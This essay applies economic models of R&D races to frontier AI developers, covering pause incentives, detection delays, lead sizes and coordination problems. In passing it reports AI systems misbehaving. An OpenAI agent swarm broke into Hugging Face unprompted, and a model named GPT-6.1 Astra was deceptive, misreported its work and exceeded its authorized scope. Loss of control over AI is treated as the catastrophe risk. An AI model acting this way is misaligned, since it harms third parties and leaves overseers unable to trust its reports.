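| Race | What the firms behind did | What may explain it |
|---|---|---|
| New disk-drive formats | Entrants moved before incumbents | Incumbents had old products to protect |
| Mature disk-drive formats | Leaders stayed ahead, and some laggards eventually sold out | Small firms licensed their improvements instead of competing |
| Processors | AMD drew level with a quarter of Intel's research spending | It could learn from Intel cheaply |
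| Human genome | Celera entered late and nearly caught up | It had a new method and free access to the leader's data |
| Patents | Losers usually kept a narrower patent, then did less related research | Secrecy hid the result, and losing still paid something |
| Software contests | Most did worse against more rivals, but the best did better | Only the best had a realistic chance of winning |

Followers did best where they could use the leader's knowledge or change the method or product to avoid the leader's strengths, and worst where they had to improve the same product in the same way as a leader that was already better at it. This fits the models in which a follower stays in the race because it can leapfrog or catch up cheaply. The evidence gives less support to a general rule that followers try harder than leaders, since most of these studies measure results rather than effort, and AMD's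 results improved while it spent far less than Intel.

None of these cases shows a small lead immediately driving out a competent rival. But a firm that quits in the first few months files no patent, releases no product and rarely appears in the data, so field studies probably overstate how persistent followers are.

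## Judging a race in which progress itself can cause disaster

In most of the races described so far, winning is safe, but some research could ruin even the winner. In *Racing to Ruin*, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms whose progress risks an event that permanently ends both firms' profits, such as a loss of control over an AI system. They ask how far the firms will go before stopping.

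The firms start level and advance at the same speed. Each earns profits throughout, which rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. A firm decides only when to stop, and can't start again. The risk comes from the progress of whichever firm is in front, and ends when both have stopped. It is as if disaster lay at some unknown point along the path, so ground already covered is safe.

### How far the firms go

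Suppose one firm has stopped and the other earns *π* a year. If the other firm also stops, its value is *π*/*r*, where *r* is the discount rate. If it continues a little longer, its profit grows at rate *g*, but it risks losing everything, with a hazard rate of *λ*. Per unit of time, it gains *gπ*/*r* and expects to lose *λπ*/*r*, so it should continue as long as *g* is greater than *λ*.

The size of the profit doesn't affect where a firm stops, because a firm that earns ten times as much stands to gain or lose ten times as much from another step. In an ordinary patent race, a bigger prize would make the firm try harder.

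In one of the paper's examples, a firm at *x* whose rival is at *y* earns a profit proportional to

e^(*βx*) × e^(*γx*) / (e^(*γx*) + e^(*γy*)).

The first part is the prize that the firm's technology makes available, and the second is the firm's share of that prize. The constant *γ* measures how much being ahead matters. The firm's profit grows at the rate *g* = *β* + *γ*(1 − share), and the hazard rate at progress *t* is *λ*₀e^(*κt*). Suppose that *β* is 0.3, *γ* is 1, *λ*₀ is 0.2 and *κ* is 0.4, and that one unit of progress takes a year.

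While the firms are level, each has half the market, so *g* is 0.8. The hazard rate reaches 0.8 after 3.47 years. If one firm stopped then, the other would stop too, because a larger share would leave it less to gain while the hazard kept rising. Neither firm goes beyond this ceiling. Fudenberg and Koh show that a firm would stop at the same point if it always wrongly believed its rival was about to stop.

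The last firm to stop goes at least as far as 1.91 years. If its rival had never left the starting point, *g* would be 0.3 + 1/(e^*t* + 1), which equals the hazard rate at 1.91 years. A rival that has made some progress holds more of the market, so the firm has more to win and stops no earlier than this.

| | Progress at which research stops | Hazard rate by then | Chance of disaster before then |
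|---|---|---|---|
| No rivalry (*γ* = 0) | 1.01 | 0.30 | 22% |
| Floor | 1.91 | 0.43 | 44% |
| Ceiling | 3.47 | 0.80 | 78% |

A more dangerous technology can be less likely to end in disaster, because the firms stop sooner. If the initial hazard rate were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the ceiling would fall to 1.73 and the chance of disaster before the firms reach it would fall to 63%.

### Why they don't stop sooner

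Suppose each firm earns 10 a year at the start and the discount rate is 10%. The table shows what each firm can expect at the outset.

| | First firm's value | Second firm's value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm advances | 100 | 100 |
| Both stop at 1.01 | 105 | 105 |
| The first stops at 1.01 and the second at 2.3 | 38 | 141 |
| Both stop at 3.47 | 73 | 73 |

Both firms would do best to stop together at 1.01. But if one stopped there, the other would continue to 2.3 and take 79% of the market. A firm that stops early therefore gives up most of its profits and still faces the risk its rival creates. At 3.47, each firm will stop as soon as the other does, so both continue until then, although both would have been better off if neither had started.

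When being ahead matters more, the firms may stop at different times. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculate, this happens once *γ* exceeds about 1.8. One firm stops and becomes the follower, while the other continues but stops short of the ceiling. The two limits also move apart. When *γ* is 4, they are 1.2 and 6.1, too wide a range for a useful forecast. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that when the winner takes nearly everything, racing is the only rational strategy, even if a disaster would strike everyone.

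### When a stop takes time to notice

Once the hazard is high enough, each firm wants to stop if its rival does too. Some AI developers say they are in this position. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said such an agreement would be hard to enforce. These statements don't commit either company to anything, so they are weak evidence of what it would do.

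A firm that stops first has to survive until its rival notices that it has stopped. In another of the paper's examples, a firm's own progress raises its profit by 50% a year, and its rival's progress lowers it by 25% a year. The hazard rate is 1, so disaster arrives after one year on average if either firm keeps going. With a current profit of 10 a year and a discount rate of 10%, each firm is worth 100 if both stop now and 11.8 if both race until disaster.

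| Average time before the rival notices | Value of stopping first |
|---|---|
| It never notices | 7.4 |
| 20 years | 10.7 |
| 15 years | 11.8 |
| 1 year | 46.8 |
| 1 month | 90.6 |

If the average delay is longer than 15 years, neither firm gains by stopping first against a rival that keeps racing, so racing until disaster is an equilibrium. Both firms stopping at once is also an equilibrium. The limit is this long because a firm gains so much from survival that even a 6% chance of the rival noticing in time makes stopping worthwhile. At a hazard rate of 0.6, the limit would be seven years.

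With faster detection, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would rather stop second. If detection takes a month on average, stopping second is worth 96 and stopping first 91. Each month in which neither stops lowers each firm's payoff by about 6, so neither should continue for long. A delay in observing rivals can help a follower overtake in ordinary races, but here it can leave both firms worse off.

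### When each firm doubts that the other will stop

A firm may also fear that its rival will never stop, whatever it sees. Suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8.3% chance (odds of 0.09 in the paper) that the other is willing to stop. The other figures stay the same, so racing on regardless is still worth 11.8.

The two firms can either stop on the same date, each trusting the other to do so, or one can stop first and hope that the other notices and follows. With a shared date, a firm may be tempted to keep going until it has proof that its rival has stopped.

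| Average time before a stop is noticed | Stop on the common date | Keep going until there is proof | Stop first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 15.1 | 14.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 year | 15.1 | 16.5 | 10.7 |
| 1 month | 15.1 | 18.7 | 14.3 |

When detection takes three years, waiting for proof is so dangerous that a firm does better to stop on the common date. When it takes one year, a firm does better to wait, so neither firm stops on that date. Stopping first is still worse than racing on, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. When detection takes a month, stopping first is better than racing on.

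Faster detection can therefore do harm unless it shortens the delay enough. In this example, the firms can no longer stop together once the average delay falls below 2.3 years, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only when it falls below about seven months. An inspection system that cut the delay from three years to one would make things worse.

Even fast detection doesn't guarantee a good outcome. With a delay of one month, two firms willing to stop could still race until disaster, with a probability of up to 38%. And if each firm put the chance of the other stopping below 4.7%, both would race even if they could see each other's decisions instantly. This threshold is low because the hazard is so high. At a hazard rate of 0.6, the threshold would be 13%, since racing would be less dangerous and a firm would lose more by stopping alone.

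More trust helps more reliably than faster detection. If the chance that a rival is willing to stop were 20% instead of 8.3%, stopping on the common date would be worth 25.9, compared with 23.2 for waiting a year for proof. So outside evaluators at AI companies may help more by giving rivals reason to believe a promise to stop than by only detecting a broken promise sooner.

### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

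*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety, whereas firms in *Racing to Ruin* cannot spend money to make their research safer. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Putting more resources into speed raises a firm's chance of being first, while putting more into safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

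The share contest in *Racing to Ruin* supports the same conclusion. With five firms tied, each would have a fifth of the market and more to take from its rivals, so the ceiling would rise from 3.47 to 4.26. The chance of disaster before the firms reached the ceiling would rise from 78% to 89%.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical number of firms, each firm races even though it expects that achieving AGI would do it more harm than good. Suppose a safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, a catastrophe costs every firm 200, and there is a 40% chance of catastrophe whoever wins. Winning is then worth 60 − 80 = −20 on average, and losing is worth −80. Each firm still wants to win because winning is better than losing by 60, the prize spread. Dziuda says in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe affects firms whether or not they take part, "so they may as well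 participate". This could explain why some AI executives call for regulation while investing heavily in the race.

Limiting firms' resources doesn't always make this race safer. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms, it can also lower the risk by leaving more money for safety. The article suggests combining a limit on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. It also reports that a public project designed for safety could make private firms more cautious.

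A firm that can credibly commit to caution may lead its rivals to slow down too, and all of them may gain. It is less clear how much one firm can achieve this way. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents an illustrative model in which restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule. Three racing labs get through the period of rapid AI progress in 18 months, while a common limit on the share of resources they devote to research would stretch it to 69 months. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which audits safety but doesn't limit speed, does not slow the race in the model because each lab still gains as much from going faster.

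### From stopping to spending a lead

*Racing to Ruin* cannot directly show how much of its lead a firm should give up for safety. In its model, the firms start level, so one is ahead only if the other has stopped for good. Pausing doesn't make the next step any safer, because the firms do no safety research.

The results also depend on firms being unable to restart once they stop, whereas an AI developer that pauses can usually resume. Fudenberg and Koh point out that the ceiling no longer holds if firms can restart. Threats to resume could keep both firms racing beyond it, but they could also persuade both to stop earlier, since each would know that if it resumed, the other would too.

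Another assumption is that the danger ends when research does. If the most advanced system remains dangerous after both firms stop, a firm faces the existing risk whatever it decides, and only the added risk from going further counts against continuing. In the share contest, that added risk is equivalent to a hazard rate of less than 0.4, while firms that are level gain 0.8 from continuing, so the ceiling disappears. A higher level of risk throughout would make firms more willing to continue, because they would have less to lose.

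*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models the leader's decision more closely. In its model, safety research gradually raises the level of capability that is safe, and disaster becomes more likely the further the leading firm moves above that level. In one equilibrium, the follower always races, while the leader advances a chosen distance above the safe level and then pauses until either safety research or the follower catches up.

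Suppose safety research raises the safe level, now 10, by 1 a year, and a firm that is racing advances by 2 a year. The leader pauses at 13 with the follower at 12. The safe level would take three years to reach 13, but the follower takes only six months, so the leader's pause lasts six months. Once the follower has caught up, both firms pause unless they are too far above the safe level, in which case both race.

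Faster safety research, a more dangerous technology and more patient firms all make this kind of pause easier to sustain. But an equilibrium in which both firms keep racing can still exist even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

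## Applying the results to frontier AI developers with a lead

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the companies themselves to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to.

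*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all voiced agreement within nine hours. Agreeing required little of them, so the companies' next actions are better evidence of whether a leader will give up part of its lead.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done since

Amodei (2026) reported on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Lotz (2026) adds, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*,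 that the company would wait longer if necessary. It will also experiment with waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Rojas (2026) reports, in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to alignment and other projects.

In late September OpenAI called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It also suspended the training that lets its most capable models use tools, and Altman told the United Nations Security Council that the company would slow down.

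### How large the leads are

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of each other, or 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei has some reason to make these leads sound short, since that makes his company's delay look like a bigger sacrifice. But other estimates of the Chinese gap are similar. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts it at up to nine months. The best *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese, so they are also some months behind the frontier.

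China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a performance gap of about 3% between US and Chinese models, the lowest on record. This can be consistent with a nine-month lag. If the best US model scores 90 on a test and the best US model nine months ago scored 87, a Chinese model that scores 87 today is about 3% and nine months behind.

A one-month lead also represents more progress than it used to. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In those figures, loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025.

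An American leader therefore has a lead of perhaps three months over its closest US rival and 6 to 12 months over China. It can slow down by only those three months on its own before a rival passes it, but by 6 to 12 months if the other US companies slow down too. Amodei accepts this limit and warns that Chinese projects will pull ahead if US companies slow by more than their lead.

That limit may be too tight for what Amodei wants to achieve. He thinks "an extra year or two" of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, but even a 12-month lead covers only the lower end of that range. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years and so would probably require an agreement with China.

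### How much of a lead six weeks uses

If the leader loses six weeks of progress while rivals keep their pace, the delay uses up 46% of a three-month lead or 23% of a six-month lead. If a rival works 20% faster during those weeks, the delay uses up 55% of the three-month lead.

But Anthropic delayed only pretraining and continued its other research. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Repeated waits would cause a longer delay. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much later superintelligence would arrive if a developer waited before using each new model for research. In the table, only the leader waits.

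| What the leader does | Delay | Share of a three-month lead | Share of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses six full weeks of progress | 42 days | 46% | 23% |
| Delays pretraining by six weeks (Lifland) | 2–3 days | 2–3% | 1–2% |
| Waits 14 days with every new model (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 41% | 20% |
| Waits 60 days with every new model (Gould and Bostock) | 126 days | 138% | 69% |

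The last three rows come from the same forecasting model, so they aren't independent evidence. They suggest that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps to it, could use up far more of its lead than the six-week delay, which drew more attention. The 60-day wait, at the low end of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for legislation, would use up more than a three-month lead, so a company is unlikely to adopt it alone. The table leaves out the effect of Anthropic moving staff off frontier work, which could matter long after January.

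### Reasons to doubt the slowdown

In September, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their proposal was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's cancelled release partly meet this challenge. Sacks also warned that slowing down lets less careful adversaries catch up, and any company that slows down voluntarily takes that risk.

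*How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes the analyst Zhang Xiaorong, who thinks the front-runners want to turn a short lead into lasting barriers. Another analyst points out that established companies can absorb the cost of tests and audits more easily than newcomers can. The article, published in mid-September, also observed that Anthropic had not slowed its own work, which was a fair criticism then but is less so now. The point about barriers still stands, because a rule that delays everyone equally preserves the leader's lead, and one with high fixed costs can extend it. A leader that supports such rules may therefore be serving its own interests, whereas one that delays only its own model gives up some of its lead.

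Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by waiting. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the company had finished pretraining one group of models and needed its computers for the next stage of training. If so, it would have lost almost nothing.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin argues that the market's reaction would also discourage a slowdown, even if the executives are sincere. AI stocks fell after the September statements. Anthropic has since gone public, so its shareholders can now react to every delay. OpenAI postponed its listing, and Altman said it could do its safety work better as a private company.

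Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, questions the case for leading. Amodei argues that a leader can pull its rivals towards safer practices, for example because researchers prefer to work for a careful company. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field, and that a company can have this influence from behind, though less of it. Mowshowitz replies that the influence is not worth encouraging others to race if even the leader's safety standards are inadequate. If a company would keep most of its influence in second place, it can also give up more of its lead.

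### Why a small lead has not driven rivals out

In theory, a small lead makes a follower quit if the follower would lose money competing against a leader that never quits, and if it can neither overtake the leader nor hide its own progress. Frontier AI meets none of these conditions well. A runner-up can still sell its models, a better training method could put it ahead, and companies keep their strongest models secret for months.

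There are also many followers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier companies in the United States and "a rotating cast of dozens" in China. If 20 developers each had an independent 2% chance of overtaking the leader in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 33%. Discouraging one of them would lower that chance only to 32%.

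In Grossman and Shapiro's model, a follower that had almost given up may start competing hard again if the leader lets the gap shrink. None of the leader's close US rivals seems to be close to giving up, so this danger is small. The leader should worry more that a close race will make everyone try harder, as it did in laboratory experiments.

### Resting on past work when AI does the research

A leader can ease off if its past work keeps producing results by itself. If past work instead makes new effort more productive, as in the variation on Doraszelski's model, the leader has more reason to keep working. AI that speeds up AI research mainly has the second effect, because a better model makes a company's researchers and computers more productive. Amodei thinks this has been the main cause of faster progress since the summer.

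Suppose the leader's AI makes its research 2.0 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the follower's older AI makes its research 1.8 times as fast. The leader then gains 0.2 months of ordinary research on the follower every month. If the leader stopped all research for six weeks, the follower would do 2.5 months' worth in that time, and the leader would need about a year to make up the difference.

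A company loses much less by pausing only pretraining, because it can keep using its existing models. Similarly, Gould and Bostock argue that waiting periods achieve less than one might expect because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

The follower may also benefit from the leader's past work, for example through *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI feel able to slow down partly because they have made distillation harder for Chinese companies. That would give them more time before those companies catch up. But in Goettler and Gordon's model of the processor industry, a lead is worth much more when the follower can't learn from the leader, so US companies may also compete harder with each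 other for first place.

### Gambles by the companies behind

In the models, followers choose riskier research, especially when a bad failure leaves them no worse off than a narrow defeat. How much an AI company loses from a failure depends partly on who pays for accidents. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a badly aligned swarm of agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A company that expected to pay only a fraction of this would take too much risk whether it was ahead or behind. Amodei therefore wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with new safety laws.

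The incidents so far don't show that followers are more reckless than leaders. The most serious involved OpenAI, and Amodei acknowledges similar but less severe ones at Anthropic. Chinese companies differ from the leaders in giving away their models' weights, which is more a commercial gamble than a technical one. Global Times reports that Chinese models account for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face. A follower that can win users this way has less need to bet on an unlikely breakthrough.

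### What second place pays

Coming second in AI pays well at present, because companies a few months behind the best can still sell their models. This should make the race less intense, but it also keeps followers in the race, since they must keep improving their models to earn that money.

Some companies also earn money from a rival's progress. Global Times puts Anthropic's payments to SpaceX, whose chief executive also runs SpaceXAI, at about $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX would presumably collect this $15 billion a year even if SpaceXAI stopped developing frontier models. In the economic models of races, this kind of reward weakens the incentive to race.

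Governments may see a much larger prize spread. In September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). If company leaders believe this, present revenues are a poor guide to how hard they will race. They could be overestimating the harm of losing, as structural biologists overestimated the harm of being scooped, but nobody has yet lost a race to superintelligence, so there are no past outcomes to compare with their estimates.

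### Holding back a finished model

Fear of a rival can make a company release a product too early. OpenAI's decision to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra while its US rivals were only months away shows that this pressure has limits. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorized scope and in how it reported its work to users. Customers also care about these faults, so the decision may have been good business as well as caution. It would have been stronger evidence of restraint if the model had been dangerous but customers had still wanted it.

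A company can also keep a model from customers and still use it for research. In September, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model stronger than GPT-6 Astra had produced a proof of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. An AI developer that delays a release risks losing the sales that come with being first, as firms do in the models of release timing, but it doesn't have to give up any research progress. To slow the race, a company has to restrict what it trains or how it uses new models internally, so Anthropic's 14-day wait matters more than a 14-day launch delay would.

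### What a leader's success tells its rivals

A leader's success can lead followers to renew their efforts if they had begun to doubt that the goal was possible. Frontier AI companies have little such doubt because they already expect rapid progress. When a rival succeeds, they learn more about their position in the race than about whether the goal is feasible.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures and predicted further "transformative capabilities" at a loss not far below the current one. He acknowledged that the figures also show competitors where OpenAI stands. They don't explain how OpenAI achieved them, so they are of limited use to a follower. The disclosure may matter more to governments and companies that have not yet invested heavily.

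Companies can also learn from each other's failures. Amodei wants every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. Drug companies responded in a similar way when a rival's drug with the same mechanism as their own failed. AI companies train their models in broadly similar ways, so an accident at one is useful evidence about the others.

### Fear of a particular winner

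Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In the models with a feared rival, each friendly firm relies on the others to do some of the work of beating that rival. There is little sign of this among the US companies, which are all still investing heavily.

One reason may be that they don't fully trust each other either. In an example from Dearnaley's comment, a company thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if the company gets there first by moving quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. Suppose that moving more carefully would raise either company's figure by 10 percentage points.

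| | Company's chance of being first | Chance that AI goes well |
|---|---|---|
| Both move quickly | 50% | 70% |
| It slows alone and loses some ground | 40% | 72% |
| It slows alone and loses a lot of ground | 25% | 67.5% |
| Both slow down | 50% | 80% |

With these figures, slowing down alone is worthwhile as long as the company's chance of being first stays above one in three. A leader with a comfortable margin could justify delaying alone, but a company that was level or behind might not be able to. Both would prefer a joint slowdown. The weak point is the 20-point difference in trust, which each company judges in its own favor. If each believes it is much safer than the other, both will hurry because each thinks the outcome will be safer if it is first.

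### Agreements, mergers and OpenAI's promise to step aside

US companies could use much more of their lead over China if they slowed down together, but antitrust law makes this difficult. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for an exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubts their sincerity, and Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Customers may object too. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a lawsuit claiming that the four companies coordinated to slow development, potentially harming paying subscribers.

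Lawyers disagree about whether an exemption is necessary. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether genuine safety cooperation can be distinguished from collusion under existing law. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman has said OpenAI doesn't need an exemption to start work on safety. A research venture is safest from challenge when at least three comparable rivals stay outside it. If Gul is right that the United States has only three frontier companies, a pact between two of them would leave one American rival outside, and the case for it would depend on counting Chinese developers as rivals. A merger would face the same problem, although a single owner would have the least reason to hurry.

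Pachocki has proposed a looser arrangement, in which each developer would commit not to go beyond a certain level of loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Unlike an equal delay for everyone, this limit can eliminate the leader's entire lead. If the leader reaches the limit three months before its rival and then needs five months for the necessary safety work, the rival catches up and both wait there. The race restarts from a tie, when effort is usually highest. Leaders should therefore prefer equal delays, while followers should prefer a common limit.

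In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but Altman (2026) leaves it out of *Our principles* and says only that OpenAI expects periods of collaboration with other AGI efforts. Euronews (2026) also noted the omission.

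OpenAI has not publicly withdrawn the promise in its charter, but a rival would be unwise to rely on it. The charter leaves the details to later agreements, and OpenAI would decide whether the other project was safe enough and close enough to building AGI. BSN made its withdrawal from the contest for Perrier believable by selling its shares. OpenAI has given up nothing comparable and still has the staff and computers to compete.

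### Making a slowdown visible

A company has little reason to match a rival's delay if it can't tell whether the delay is real. Amodei's first proposal was to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, including offices, badges and laptops. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar programme in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

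An embedded evaluator, unlike published loss figures, could confirm that a company had not started a training run, or that it was keeping to a 14-day wait, without revealing how far ahead the company was. But rivals benefit only when they hear the result. If an evaluator needed three months to publish its findings, a six-week delay would be over before anyone could respond to it.

Loss figures are quicker to share but easier to misread. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's do, which makes their loss per piece look lower. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve in December but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models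 learn to solve problems and write code, so a company could stay within a limit on loss while its models kept improving.

How much it helps companies to see whether their rivals have slowed down depends on how they would respond. Martin calls their situation a prisoner's dilemma. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each company would keep racing even if it knew the other had stopped, so better information wouldn't change their behavior without a penalty for racing. But he also describes companies that won't slow down without some assurance about their rivals. Such companies could slow down together if evaluators made a delay visible, although in *Racing to Ruin*, speeding up detection somewhat can do harm if it is still too slow.

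Chinese developers are outside these arrangements, and Amodei acknowledges that an agreement with China would be difficult to verify. Until someone solves that problem, evaluators can help US companies trust one another to delay jointly, but the companies' lead of 6 to 12 months over China still limits how long they can delay.
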